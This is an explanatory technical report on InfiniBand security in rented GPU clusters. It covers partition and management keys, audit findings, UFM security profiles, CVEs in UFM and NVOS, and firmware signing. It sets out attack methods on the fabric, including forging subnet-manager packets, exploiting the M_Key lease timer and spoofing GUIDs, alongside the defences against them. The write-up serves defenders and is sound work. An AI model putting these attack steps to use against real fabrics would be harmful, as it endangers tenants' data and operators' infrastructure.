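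The attack needed two users on one server, without virtualization to divide the adapter between them. A customer who rents whole servers does not share an adapter with strangers. A provider that puts several customers' containers on one server cannot rely on P_Keys to separate them unless it also divides the adapter into virtual ports. UFM can report P_Key violations on both virtual and physical ports, according to NVIDIA's list of new features.

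Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* warns that partitioning "does not protect an InfiniBand fabric" and isolates only the traffic of virtual machines on a host. Taken literally, that understates what a switch can do, since a correct partition table at the switch port also separates whole servers. But Oracle adds that a fabric is only as secure as its least secure host, which is a reasonable warning wherever the switch's partition check or the M_Keys are missing.

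### What auditors found in rented clusters

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, rates companies that rent out GPUs. For its 2026 ratings it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth, mostly between April and July. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published in August, describes the security problems the firm found, including two InfiniBand fabrics with badly configured keys. The testers needed only a standard package of InfiniBand diagnostic programs to find either problem, and on one of the clusters the provider had already installed it.

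On one fabric, the testers queried the subnet administrator and received 532 host names and endpoints. The names revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal partitions. The testers' port had a partition key (P_Key) for a new partition, 0xa601, but the default P_Key, 0xffff, was still active. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default P_Key and change the SA_Key, a value that marks a request to the subnet administrator as trusted.

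This test seems to date from before the 2026 round. Nanos and colleagues report that after SemiAnalysis published an earlier finding about visible endpoints, the provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence. The team argued that the sentence could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the date of the test from December to November.

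The other fabric had no M_Key. Its provider said that the cluster was still being commissioned and that it had skipped setting one in its hurry to hand over the machines. The testers could list 80 nodes on this fabric, but their own four could not reach one another with ibping, which sends a small test message between two InfiniBand ports. The article gives those nodes' partition keys as 0x7001 for an isolated partition and 0x7fff for the default partition, and describes both as full memberships.

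The matching rule gives a different answer for those two values:

| Reported value | Top bit | Partition (lower 15 bits) | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0xa601 | 1 | 0x2601 | Full |
| 0xffff | 1 | 0x7fff, the default | Full |
| 0x7001 | 0 | 0x7001 | Limited |
| 0x7fff | 0 | 0x7fff, the default | Limited |

The article and the rule could both be right if 0x7001 and 0x7fff are names of partitions rather than the keys in the adapters' tables. A full member's keys would then be 0xf001 and 0xffff. NVIDIA's tools often name a partition by the lower 15 bits of its key and show the membership separately. OpenSM ignores the top bit of the keys in its partition file, and NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Network* gives 0x1 to 0x7fff as the valid range.

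What went wrong on the 80-node fabric depends on which interpretation is correct, and the published values do not settle it.

If the values are the actual table entries, the four nodes were limited members of both partitions. Limited members of a partition cannot communicate with each other, which would explain the failed ibping. The partitions would then have been too strict rather than too loose, because the testers' nodes also could not have sent data to other limited members of the default partition. P_Keys would have had no bearing on the 80 visible nodes, since programs such as ibnetdiscover map a fabric with SMPs, which ignore partitions, and devices with no M_Key set answer SMPs from any node.

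If the values are partition names and the memberships were full, the four nodes should have been able to reach one another through either partition, so something else must have stopped ibping, such as a switch port whose table lacked the right key. This case would be more serious for other customers, because the testers' nodes could probably have sent packets to all 80 nodes through the default partition.

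The first explanation, with limited keys, seems more likely because it accounts for the failed ibping without any additional fault. The article also gives values with the top bit set for the 532-endpoint fabric, which suggests that the testers were copying table entries there. But they may have read the two fabrics in different ways, and the phrase "full membership" could have come from the provider.

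The 532-endpoint fabric is easier to interpret because the key 0xffff unambiguously means full membership in the default partition. The testers' port could therefore have exchanged packets with any other port that held a default key, though the testers did not try this. If the subnet administrator was set up to list only ports that share a usable partition with the requesting host, the same membership would also have exposed the long list of host names. The advice to delete the default P_Key probably meant removing the tenant's full membership, since the fabric needs the partition itself.

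Telling these faults apart matters because each has its own remedy. UFM's defaults leave most of the relevant protections off:

| Setting | What it controls | UFM's default | NVIDIA's advice for shared fabrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in the default partition | Whether tenants can reach one another through it | Full | Limited |
| P_Key checks in switches | Whether a forged key gets past the first switch | On, both directions | On |
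| M_Key | Who can change a device's settings, and at higher levels who can read them | Zero, with no separate keys per port | A different random key per port, also required for reading |
| SA_Key | Which requests the subnet administrator trusts | 1 | A random value |
| Enhanced trust model | What the subnet administrator does for untrusted hosts | Off | On |

An operator who fills in every P_Key table correctly but leaves the M_Key at zero could still let tenants map the fabric. Strong M_Keys don't stop two tenants from exchanging data if both are full members of the default partition. NVIDIA's public documentation gives the SA_Key's default as 1, so sending that value doesn't authenticate the sender.

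The two cases show that providers have given outside testers clusters with such mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are. SemiAnalysis did not report how many of the 32 clusters used InfiniBand, and at least one of the two cases seems to come from an earlier round. The firm says every provider it notified either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one. Neither case involved an attack on the P_Key check, and the testers did not report reading any other customer's traffic over InfiniBand.

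### UFM's security profiles

NVIDIA had acknowledged the problem in its June post, before the August article appeared. It wrote that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, and that a small error in tenant isolation could expose sensitive data. Its solution was three UFM profiles, each of which applies a group of settings at once.

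The General profile is for a single-tenant fabric. Bare Metal Cloud is for providers that rent whole servers to several tenants, and Secured Bare Metal Cloud is a stricter version. NVIDIA's *Optional Configurations*, a chapter of the UFM manual, gives the details under slightly different names. It describes a setting called cloud_profile that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Value 0, which adds no protection, appears to correspond to General.

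| Protection | General (0) | Bare Metal Cloud (1) | Secured Bare Metal Cloud (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited membership in the default partition | Not added | On | On |
| Extra checks on partition lists | Not added | On | On |
| M_Keys and other management keys from a changing random seed | Not added | Not added | On |
| Random SA_Key, enhanced trust model and limits on registrations | Not added | Not added | On |
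| Limit on the rate of management packets from each host | Not added | Not added | On |
| List of ports that may run a subnet manager | Not added | Not added | Required |

One of the extra checks verifies that "all HCAs" belong to the same P_Key. NVIDIA presumably means all the adapters in one server, since putting every adapter on the fabric into one partition would leave tenants unseparated. A GPU server may have eight adapters, and an administrator who moves only seven of them to a new tenant's partition leaves the server connected to the old tenant's partition. Another check looks for ports with more than one P_Key assigned to the first position in the table, the position some software uses by default.

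On the 532-endpoint fabric that SemiAnalysis tested, the Bare Metal Cloud profile would have replaced the 0xffff key with 0x7fff but left the SA_Key at its default. On the 80-node fabric, it would not have set an M_Key, so the testers could still have mapped the nodes. Of the two profiles for shared fabrics, only the secured one covers both faults, but it would not fix a tenant's own partition in which every server is a limited member.

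Setup also takes more than "one click". According to the manual, the administrator edits a configuration file and restarts UFM. Under the secured profile, UFM will not start until someone has listed the ports that may run a subnet manager. That is a sensible safeguard, but an engineer in a hurry could avoid it by choosing the weaker profile. The default is still 0. NVIDIA's June post includes the key that protects performance counters among those the secured profile turns on, but the manual leaves it out.

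NVIDIA says it will add new protections to the profiles as it develops them, so operators who use a profile should get those protections when they upgrade. This would help with settings that administrators forget or misunderstand. It cannot help if an administrator enters the wrong GUID in a tenant's list, because UFM cannot distinguish that entry from a correct one.

To catch that kind of mistake, a provider has to compare the partitions with its records of who rents which server. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, a program that automates the setup of rented servers, does this every 60 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*. It reads the memberships from UFM, adds any that are missing and removes any that don't match a current rental. It also raises an alert if a tenant's port is a full member of the default partition. When a tenant leaves, the controller keeps the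 server out of use until UFM confirms that none of its ports remains in the old partition.

The comparison can take about a minute to detect a wrong membership, and the controller may be unable to remove one in a partition whose number is outside the range it manages. The controller also relies on UFM to report the actual state of the fabric.

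## Can a tenant or an intruder take over the fabric's management?

Partitions protect tenants only while a trustworthy operator controls the subnet manager, which assigns them. Anyone who took over the subnet manager's role could rewrite the partition tables and redirect traffic as freely as a dishonest operator. An attacker might try to send the manager's messages from another host, make one device pass for another, or break into the operator's management software. Root access to a rented server is a good starting point for forging messages or identities. Breaking into the software usually requires access to the management network.

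### Posing as the subnet manager

A switch or adapter applies the settings in any well-formed subnet management packet (SMP) unless the subnet manager has given it a management key (M_Key), which is a 64-bit value. A device with an M_Key compares that key with the one in each SMP it receives. According to NVIDIA, if the two differ, the device drops the packet and can send the manager a "Bad M_Key" trap. Each adapter port has an M_Key, and each switch has one for the whole device.

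How much the key protects depends on a second setting, the protection level:

| Protection level | Can a sender without the key change settings? | Can it read settings? | What does the port return if asked for its M_Key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | The key |
| 1 | No | Yes | Zero |
| 2 or 3 | No | No | Nothing |

Level 0 may stop a misconfigured second manager from changing settings by accident, but an attacker can read the key and then use it. Level 1 hides the key but still lets any host that can send SMPs map the fabric, as SemiAnalysis's testers did where no key was set. NVIDIA recommends level 2, and its subnet manager uses that level by default when an operator turns M_Keys on.

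The slides *L M N O P Keys* (Coulter, 2014) describe this problem at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a group communication library worked only if ordinary users could send management datagrams. The same access let any user flood the subnet manager, disable ports (including the manager's own) or start a rogue manager. The laboratory could not withdraw the access without giving up the library, so it set an M_Key at protection level 2. A cloud provider has even less choice, because a tenant with root access decides what the users of its server may send.

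The Los Alamos configuration used one M_Key for the entire fabric. The slides give its value as 3, which may have been a placeholder for a public talk. Even a random shared key is risky, because anyone who copies it from one link can reconfigure every device. At Los Alamos, the diagnostic programs also needed the key, so the administrators put it in a settings file.

According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations still use a single M_Key. NVIDIA's subnet manager can now generate a different random key for each port. With per-port keys, a tenant who somehow extracted its own adapter's M_Key could reconfigure only that adapter. It could not change the neighbouring switch port's partition table, which stops forged partition keys.

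The manager can also replace the keys on a schedule, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. NVIDIA recommends replacing them every 24 hours and allows intervals as short as 10 minutes. Replacing keys does little against an eavesdropper who can keep reading the link, because the packet that installs a new key carries it unencrypted.

An attacker might instead try to take control from the real manager. *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks* (Schmitt, 2019), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a hypothetical attacker who manufactures counterfeit adapters with very low GUIDs. The low GUID would let the attacker's manager win a tie with a real manager of equal priority.

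Two settings limit which managers can take over from the master. The operator gives all of its managers a secret, the SM_Key, and a master hands over control only to a manager that has it. The operator can also list the GUIDs of the devices that may run a manager, or forbid any second manager, and the master then ignores takeover requests from other devices. The list is weak on its own, because GUIDs are not secret and a host may be able to change its GUID.

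Both settings affect only what a genuine manager does. A rogue program can send SMPs directly to the switches without asking for a handover, and the M_Key is the main obstacle there. On a small test network that apparently had no M_Key in force, Schmitt used an ordinary host to disable the switch port that connected the master manager to the fabric. The master stopped answering the standby's polls, and after at least 10 seconds a waiting manager could take over. Schmitt could then turn the port back on to restore normal traffic. With an M_Key, the switch would have dropped the request to disable the port. The method also had limits if the manager ran on a switch, because disabling all of the switch's ports might be irreversible without physical access.

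### When the real manager goes silent

If the manager's server fails and its record of the M_Keys is lost, a replacement cannot configure any device. The InfiniBand specification therefore includes a lease period. When a device receives a packet with the wrong key, it reports this to the manager and starts the lease timer. If it gets no response before the lease expires, it stops requiring the key so that a new manager can configure it, but it cannot tell a legitimate new manager from a rogue one.

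NVIDIA recommends a lease of 60 seconds. A setting of 0 makes the lease infinite, so the protection never lapses. Suppose the real manager is down for two minutes, and an attacker who can send SMPs takes advantage of this:

| Time | Event | With a lease of 60 seconds | With a lease of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The manager stops responding | The port still requires its key | The port still requires its key |
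| 20 s | The attacker sends new settings with a wrong key | The port drops the packet, reports it and starts a 60-second wait | The port drops the packet and reports it |
| 80 s | Nobody has responded | The port stops requiring the key | The port still requires its key |
| 81 s | The attacker tries again | The port accepts the settings, which can include a new M_Key | The port drops the packet |
| 120 s | The real manager returns | It may find that the port now requires a key it does not have | It uses its old key and carries on |

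The attacker could also change the port's lease to 0 at the 81-second mark and so keep the real manager out indefinitely.

The wait starts only when a packet with the wrong key arrives, so the manager's silence alone does not remove the protection. That packet need not come from an attacker. Coulter's slides, under the heading "Unexpected Fallout", show three spine switches at Los Alamos reporting wrong keys within a single second. The slides do not give the cause, but it could have been a diagnostic program that lacked the new key. A working manager would normally respond to such reports in time, but they still make a real attack harder to spot in the log.

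The same slides appear to show an unnoticed error in the lease. The laboratory's configuration file specified 604,800 seconds (one week), but a query to one port returned 14,976 seconds (about four hours and ten minutes). The lease field has 16 bits and cannot hold a number above 65,535, so the longest finite lease is about 18 hours. Dividing 604,800 by 65,536 leaves a remainder of exactly 14,976, so the software probably discarded the bits that did not fit. The port's protection would then have lapsed much sooner than the administrators intended.

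Setting the lease to 0 avoids this exposure, but the operator then needs reliable copies of the keys, for example on a standby manager. Without them, someone may have to reset every device by hand after a failure. A 60-second lease is reasonably safe if a standby with the keys takes over within a minute, or if no tenant can send SMPs.

The SMP firewall is meant to stop tenants from taking over the fabric's management. It is a setting that makes the adapter's firmware block the host from sending or receiving SMPs. Oracle added it to cover periods when the manager is absent, and NVIDIA recommends it for every host that does not run a manager. Because a tenant with root access could otherwise turn it off, the operator also needs Secure Host, which stops the host from changing the adapter's settings.

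The firewall covers only the hosts where the operator has turned it on. An intruder who breaks into a storage server without the firewall can still send SMPs from there, and so can anyone who connects their own device to a spare switch port. The firewall also works only while the adapter runs the vendor's firmware, so operators who rely on it need adapters that reject unsigned firmware.

### Posing as another device

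Partition memberships are tied to GUIDs, so an attacker might try to make one server's adapter report another's GUID. Oracle found that a host with root access to its adapter can change the adapter's GUIDs. NVIDIA's 2025 blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, however, describes GUIDs as hard-coded and calls spoofing "nearly impossible".

NVIDIA's own security guide supports Oracle by advising that the manager not trust information from an untrusted adapter. The method was not new, as Schmitt cited a 2012 paper with instructions for changing an adapter's GUIDs. In 2019, Schmitt found that the standard firmware tool still had the option, though the thesis does not report a completed change. Schmitt's attempts to forge a LID, the address that the manager assigns, all failed. "Nearly impossible" may therefore be fair for an ordinary user, but it is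 wrong for a tenant with root access. Oracle treats GUIDs as changeable even though its adapters accept only signed firmware.

Suppose a tenant on host C makes its adapter report host B's GUID. On its next sweep, the manager finds the same GUID at two ports. NVIDIA's manager detects this and isolates the devices by leaving them unconfigured. C doesn't get into B's partition, but both hosts lose their connections. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt B's training job would have succeeded, and would have lost only one rented server's connection.

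Duplicate detection also works only when both devices are present. If B is switched off for repair, the manager finds its GUID only at C's port and detects no duplicate. An adapter can also falsely report its type. If it reports that it is a switch, the manager's map of the fabric will be wrong.

To deal with both kinds of lie, an operator can tell the manager in advance what it should find at each switch port. It does this with a static topology file, which has one entry for each link. For part of the earlier example with two leaf and two spine switches, the file might contain these entries (with invented, shortened GUIDs):

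| Switch GUID | Port | Neighbour GUID | Neighbour port | Neighbour type | Link state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0xa001 (Leaf 1) | 1 | 0xb011 (host A) | 1 | HCA | Active |
| 0xa001 (Leaf 1) | 2 | 0xb013 (host C) | 1 | HCA | Active |
| 0xa001 (Leaf 1) | 31 | 0xa003 (Spine 1) | 1 | Switch | Active |
| 0xa002 (Leaf 2) | 1 | 0xb012 (host B) | 1 | HCA | Active |

If C now reports 0xb012, the manager compares it with the 0xb013 expected at port 2 of Leaf 1. According to Oracle, it disables only that port, so B keeps its connection. The check also works when B is switched off. If the manager discovers a device that is not in the file, it alerts UFM and leaves the device unconfigured. It repeats the comparison during its regular sweeps. As of 2019, Schmitt had found no way to make OpenSM refuse a newly connected host.

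The file ties a GUID to a place in the fabric, but it does not prove which device is there. Someone with access to the racks could replace A's adapter with another that reports A's GUID, and the manager would not detect the swap. The operator also has to keep the file up to date, because if a technician replaces a faulty adapter and nobody changes its entry, the manager will reject a legitimate server.

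Servers that divide one adapter among several virtual machines have a similar problem with virtual GUIDs. UFM can keep a list of the virtual GUIDs that belong to each physical adapter.

### How Oracle protects its GB200 clusters

Oracle rents out whole GB200 servers on InfiniBand and has described how it combines these controls. Its account includes no test results, figures on attempted attacks or outside review, so it is better evidence of what a careful provider can configure than of how well the configuration resists attack.

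Oracle's engineers assumed that tenants would have root access, would use the adapter aggressively and would eventually hit every edge case the specification allows. They found little public guidance detailed enough to help, so they asked their hardware vendor about undocumented behaviour, joined the InfiniBand Trade Association to get the specifications, and tested settings in a laboratory before automating them. The controls apply to a server from the factory until a customer returns it.

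1. Manufacture. While the manufacturing teams test each assembled rack, they record the GUIDs of all its switches and hosts. Oracle stores these in its inventory system.
2. Installation. Oracle's control plane, the software that allocates machines to customers, combines the recorded GUIDs with the planned cabling to produce the static topology file. The file describes every link in the fabric. The process is automatic and covers the replacement of faulty hardware.
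3. Preparation. Before a customer gets the server, Oracle turns on the SMP firewall and locks the setting with a private key.
4. Rental. The control plane creates a partition with its own P_Key for each new cluster, and adds the GUIDs of the customer's adapters to it. Each server is a full member of this partition and a limited member of the default one.
5. Operation. The manager gives every switch and adapter a different M_Key, which Oracle calls a MAD key, and replaces the keys daily. Oracle runs its manager at the highest priority and requires the SM_Key for a handover. Wrong M_Keys, SA_Keys and P_Keys all trigger reports or alerts for its staff.
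6. Return. When the customer terminates the server, the control plane removes its GUIDs from the partition.

Oracle's control plane also compares its own records with the subnet manager's from time to time, which should catch a partition change that failed or that someone made outside the control plane. Oracle does not say how often it runs this comparison.

Tenants can still query the subnet administrator, because the SMP firewall does not block these queries. A tenant could try to overload the manager with them, so Oracle limits the rate on the manager's own adapter. One limit applies to all management datagrams together, and others apply to each host's average rate and to short bursts. Sensitive requests, such as those for GUIDs, must also contain the SA_Key, which Oracle changes periodically.

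Schmitt's thesis gives a rough idea of how much traffic a few hosts can produce. Ten copies of a program that sends test messages, running on two hosts, generated about 582,000 packets per second without major packet loss or other visible harm. A test message needs only a simple reply, but the subnet administrator may have to look up a path, so a much smaller flood of requests might slow it down.

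Oracle's layers partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. A tenant who got past the firewall would still need the M_Key of each device they wanted to change, and if those keys lapsed while the manager was down, the firewall would still block the tenant's SMPs. Oracle does not give its lease period or protection level. It says M_Keys block write requests but does not say whether they block reads, so a host without the firewall might be able to read other devices' settings.

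The scheme also concentrates power in the control plane and the manager's server. Oracle keeps the partition configuration in what it calls "a secure box" and changes it only through a protected internal pipeline. An intruder who got into that pipeline could issue changes that every switch and adapter would accept as genuine.

### Breaking into the management software

UFM is just as attractive a target for an intruder, because someone who controls the UFM server does not need to guess an M_Key or fake a GUID. On 25 August 2026, public vulnerability databases published five flaws in UFM Enterprise, each with a CVE number (the standard identifier for a published flaw) and a severity score out of 10.

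stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) describes the most serious, in which specially crafted web requests to UFM could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. A second, which appears in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24169*, lets a user with an ordinary account inject code through the interface for managing plugins. For the flaws in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24168* and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24167*, the attacker must already be a UFM administrator. The last, in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24166*, is a cryptographic key that NVIDIA built into the software.

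| Flaw | Part of UFM | Severity | Access needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24170 | Web interface | 8.8 (high) | Adjacent network, and possibly an account | Running code, higher privileges |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plugin management | 8.0 (high) | Adjacent network and an ordinary account | Running code, higher privileges, disclosure of data |
| CVE-2026-24168 | Interface to the ibdiagnet diagnostic program | 6.8 (medium) | Adjacent network and an administrator's account | Running code, higher privileges, disclosure of data |
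| CVE-2026-24167 | User management | 6.8 (medium) | Adjacent network and an administrator's account | Running code, higher privileges, disclosure of data |
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management | 5.1 (medium) | Local access, no account | Disclosure of data, higher privileges |

"Adjacent network" means that the attacker must be on the same local network as the target or on one closely connected to it. For UFM's web interface, this would normally be the out-of-band management network.

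The record for the web-interface flaw contradicts itself on whether an attacker needs an account. Its text refers to an "authenticated user", but the scoring data in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) give the privileges required as "none". The other scoring inputs are identical to the plugin flaw's, so this entry alone explains why this flaw scores 8.8 and the plugin flaw 8.0. If no account is needed, anyone who can reach the web page might be able to take over the fabric. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) lists NVIDIA as the body that assigned the record and shows no known exploitation as of late August. Until NVIDIA resolves the contradiction, operators should assume that no account is needed.

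The two flaws that require an administrator's account still matter, even though a UFM administrator can already reconfigure the fabric. An operator may give staff such accounts without giving them control of the server UFM runs on. An attacker who can run commands on that server could probably alter the logs and copy the management keys, along with any root credentials that UFM keeps for hosts.

A built-in key is normally the same in every copy of the software, so someone who extracts it from one installation can try it on others. This vulnerability has a lower score because the attacker needs local access and the attack is complex.

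Operators can fix the web-interface flaw by upgrading. According to stack.watch, it affects general releases before 6.24.1-5 and long-term support releases before 6.23.20-3, 6.19.15 or 6.15.17, depending on the line. The revision history in NVIDIA's UFM manual dates version 6.25.1 to 2 June and 6.26.1 to 10 August (NVIDIA, 2026). If stack.watch's list is right, an operator who had installed the June release was safe from this flaw before it became public.

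UFM has had an authentication flaw before. *CVE-2024-0130 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit by sending a malformed request through the Ethernet management interface. The possible results included higher privileges, altered data and a loss of service.

The switches run their own management software. NVOS, the Linux-based operating system on NVIDIA's newer InfiniBand and NVLink switches, received security fixes in February and August 2026.

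The August flaw affects remote logins to switches that an administrator has set to accept only cryptographic keys, not passwords. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), the administrator could inadvertently enable another login method while this mode was on, which might let an intruder in if nobody had replaced the default password. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) scores the flaw 7.1 and classes the attack as complex and launched from an adjacent network. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 25.0.2.6077 for NVIDIA's InfiniBand XDR switches and 25.0.2.4438 for GB300 systems.

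Schmitt warned in 2019 that administrators might never change the default passwords on their switches. Schmitt's attempt to use a switch's console port failed because the port stopped responding about 10 minutes after the switch powered on, perhaps to save power.

The February fixes covered three flaws in NVUE, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), which lists NVIDIA's own notice. Administrators use the NVUE interface to configure NVOS and Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's system for Ethernet switches. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists two of the flaws with a score of 8.0. One let a user with few privileges run an unauthorized command (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-33179*, 2026), and the other let such a user inject a command (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-33180*, 2026).

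NVIDIA rated the unauthorized-command flaw as exploitable from an adjacent network, while the US standards institute NIST rated it as exploitable from any network. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) attributes NIST's choice to a lack of available information. NIST's harsher rating therefore reflects caution and is not evidence that anyone can attack these switches from the internet.

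Sources differ slightly on which versions fixed the February flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists NVOS 25.02.2452, 25.02.4282 and 25.02.5030 "and earlier" as affected. Those are probably the first fixed versions, because AhnLab also lists Cumulus Linux 5.14 as affected, while Vulners lists only versions before 5.14.

An intruder who controls one switch's operating system can affect less of the fabric than one who controls UFM, but could still disrupt every host whose traffic passes through that switch. If the operator runs the subnet manager on a switch, an intruder who controls that switch could take over the fabric.

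Tenants should not be able to reach UFM's web page or a switch's login prompt from their rented servers. Whether they can depends on how well the operator has separated the management network. In NVIDIA's DGX B300 design, that network also connects the servers' baseboard management controllers. If a tenant took over its own server's controller, a single mistake in the operator's network rules might therefore let it reach UFM.

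## How is switch firmware signed and checked?

Partition checks and management keys work only if the switches run the code their maker intended. An intruder who replaced a switch's firmware could turn off both, and might be able to copy or alter tenants' data, without compromising the subnet manager. To prevent this, NVIDIA signs its firmware, and a device that supports signed updates rejects any file without a valid signature. NVIDIA has published the steps of this check for its adapters but has disclosed much less about its switches.

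### The layers of code in a switch

A switch can contain several chips that run their own code or hold programmable logic:

| Layer | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Switch firmware | The switching chip | Answers the subnet manager and controls how the chip forwards packets |
| Start-up firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | The control processor, an ordinary CPU | Tests the hardware and loads the operating system |
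| Operating system | The control processor | Lets administrators log in, and sometimes runs a subnet manager |
| Board controller firmware | The baseboard management controller | Monitors temperature, fans and power |
| Board logic | A programmable logic chip (CPLD) | Controls functions such as the order in which parts power on |
| Transceiver firmware | The plugs of optical cables | Controls the conversion between electrical signals and light |

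Managed switches have a control processor that runs an operating system, either NVOS or the older MLNX-OS. In the Quantum-2 generation, the QM9700 and QM9701 are managed and run MLNX-OS, according to NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*. An example in NVIDIA's NVOS manual shows a QM9700 part number, so some of these switches may run NVOS. The newer Quantum-X800 switches, the Q3200-RA and Q3400-RA, run NVOS on a four-core Intel processor, according to NVIDIA's datasheet.

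The QM9790 is an unmanaged Quantum-2 switch. It has no switch operating system such as NVOS, and no management or console port. An intruder therefore has no login prompt or web page to attack, and the recent NVOS flaws cannot affect it. But administrators have to update its firmware from outside, and NVIDIA tells them to use a separate program such as flint. On managed switches, MLNX-OS updates the firmware automatically.

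Flint can run on a host and send new firmware across the fabric. NVIDIA's *Burning a Firmware Image* includes an example for an older switch, which the administrator identifies by its LID. If an intruder on a host could send update commands to a switch this way, the signature check might be the only remaining obstacle.

The NVOS switch operating system comes with a default version of the switch firmware and tries to install it during an upgrade. An administrator can also supply a different firmware file. Some switches can replace both the operating system and the firmware while traffic continues to flow, so tenants might not notice that the code carrying their data has changed. The subnet manager normally has to approve this kind of upgrade, but NVIDIA provides an option to skip the approval.

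Transceivers get their firmware updates through the switch or adapter they plug into. NVIDIA warns that if an administrator updates every cable on an unmanaged switch at once and the links do not come back, the connection to the switch is permanently lost. It recommends updating half of the cables first.

### A signed update, step by step

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The vendor signs the firmware with a private key, which it keeps secret, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone may know the public key, because it cannot produce signatures.

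NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, a chapter of an older tools manual (version 4.18), explains how to sign a file. NVIDIA's newer manual, version 4.36, leaves the signing steps out of that chapter but still lists the device's checks. Together they describe this sequence for adapters:

1. Preparation. The signer puts eight public keys and a list of forbidden versions into the firmware file. This has to happen before signing, so that the signature covers them.
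2. Hash. The signing program reduces the file to a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. It uses SHA-256 with a 2,048-bit key and SHA-512 with a 4,096-bit key.
3. Signature. The program encrypts the hash with the private key. It adds the result to the file, along with an identifier for the key pair.
4. Delivery. An administrator sends the file to the device from its host, over the network or through a board controller. The update program cannot write to the device's flash memory directly, because the running firmware blocks those commands. It has to give the file to the running firmware instead.
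5. Signature check. The running firmware checks the signature with a public key that it already holds. If it does not recognise the signer's key, the update fails.
6. Other checks. The firmware confirms that the file is for the same device model, that the new version also enforces signed updates, and that the version is not on the forbidden list.
7. Activation. The device stores the new firmware and starts running it after a reset. A power failure during the update should not leave the device unusable.

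The signatures use RSA, which can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the file's hash is 13. To make the signature, the vendor raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. To check it, the device raises 7 to the third power, which gives 343, and divides by 55. The remainder is 13, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes the file so that its hash becomes 14, the old signature still gives 13, so the device rejects the file.

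With numbers this small, an attacker could find a signature for 14 by trying all 55 possibilities, or work out the private key by factoring 55 into 5 and 11. A 2,048-bit key uses a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of that size on existing computers. Real signatures also pad the hash in a fixed format, which blocks some algebraic shortcuts.

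Without a private key, NVIDIA's signing command adds only a SHA-256 hash to the file. Like a packet checksum, this hash cannot stop an attacker, who can change the file and compute a new hash. NVIDIA's tools can also sign through a hardware security module, a device that uses a private key without revealing it.

A firmware file may carry two signatures, one for each key length. NVIDIA provides this option for the transition between key lengths, because older firmware can check only 2,048-bit signatures.

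New firmware must also enforce signed updates. Otherwise, an attacker could install a genuine old version that lacks the signature check, then use it to install any firmware. The device-model check relies on the PSID, a short text code in each firmware file that identifies a hardware configuration. Flint has an option to override its own comparison of PSIDs. This should not affect the running firmware's comparison, but NVIDIA does not say how the two interact.

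The firmware includes the public keys, so the switch probably checks each update against the keys in the version already installed. Anyone who got a single file with their own keys past that check could then control which later updates the switch accepts.

### How much of this applies to switches?

NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features History*, part of the Quantum-2 switch firmware release notes, lists support for "Secure Firmware and Secure Firmware Boot" in version 31.2010.1310. But the 4.36 manual still states that signed updates work "only on ConnectX-4 onwards adapter cards", which, taken literally, excludes every switch.

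The release notes are more convincing because they refer specifically to Quantum-2. The sentence in the tools manual may be old, or NVIDIA may have meant only to exclude adapters before ConnectX-4. The manual also describes debug tokens for switches, which would have little purpose if switches had no locked functions.

| Device | What NVIDIA has published about signing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
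| ConnectX-4 and later adapters | The steps and checks of a signed update | Which security settings a particular card has |
| Quantum-2 switches | Support for secure firmware and secure boot since 31.2010.1310 | The key length, the forbidden versions and whether every switch has the checks turned on |
| Quantum-X800 switches | Security for the CPU, board logic and switching chip "based on IRoT" | What the chips check and whose keys they use |
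| Switches with NVOS | Secure boot for the bootloader, kernel and kernel modules | Who signs each stage |

IRoT presumably stands for "internal root of trust", a component inside a chip that makes the first check at start-up. A later Quantum-2 release, 31.2010.2036, added "security enhancements" to the QM9790, but NVIDIA did not describe them. NVIDIA's parts list for Quantum-X800 clusters labels a ConnectX-8 adapter "Secure Boot Enabled", but not the Q3400 switches. This may be only a difference in how NVIDIA describes its products.

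A Quantum-2 switch probably checks its updates much as an adapter does, since the same tools work with both. To confirm this, an operator would have to ask NVIDIA or test a switch with an altered firmware file.

NVIDIA supplies a program called cpldupdate for updating the board logic, and describes the data files and commands without mentioning a signature. On recent switches, the program can bypass the switch firmware and drive the logic chip's programming pins directly. The root of trust on Quantum-X800 switches may protect the board logic, but NVIDIA's description of the older Quantum models does not mention such protection.

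### Why signed updates need secure boot

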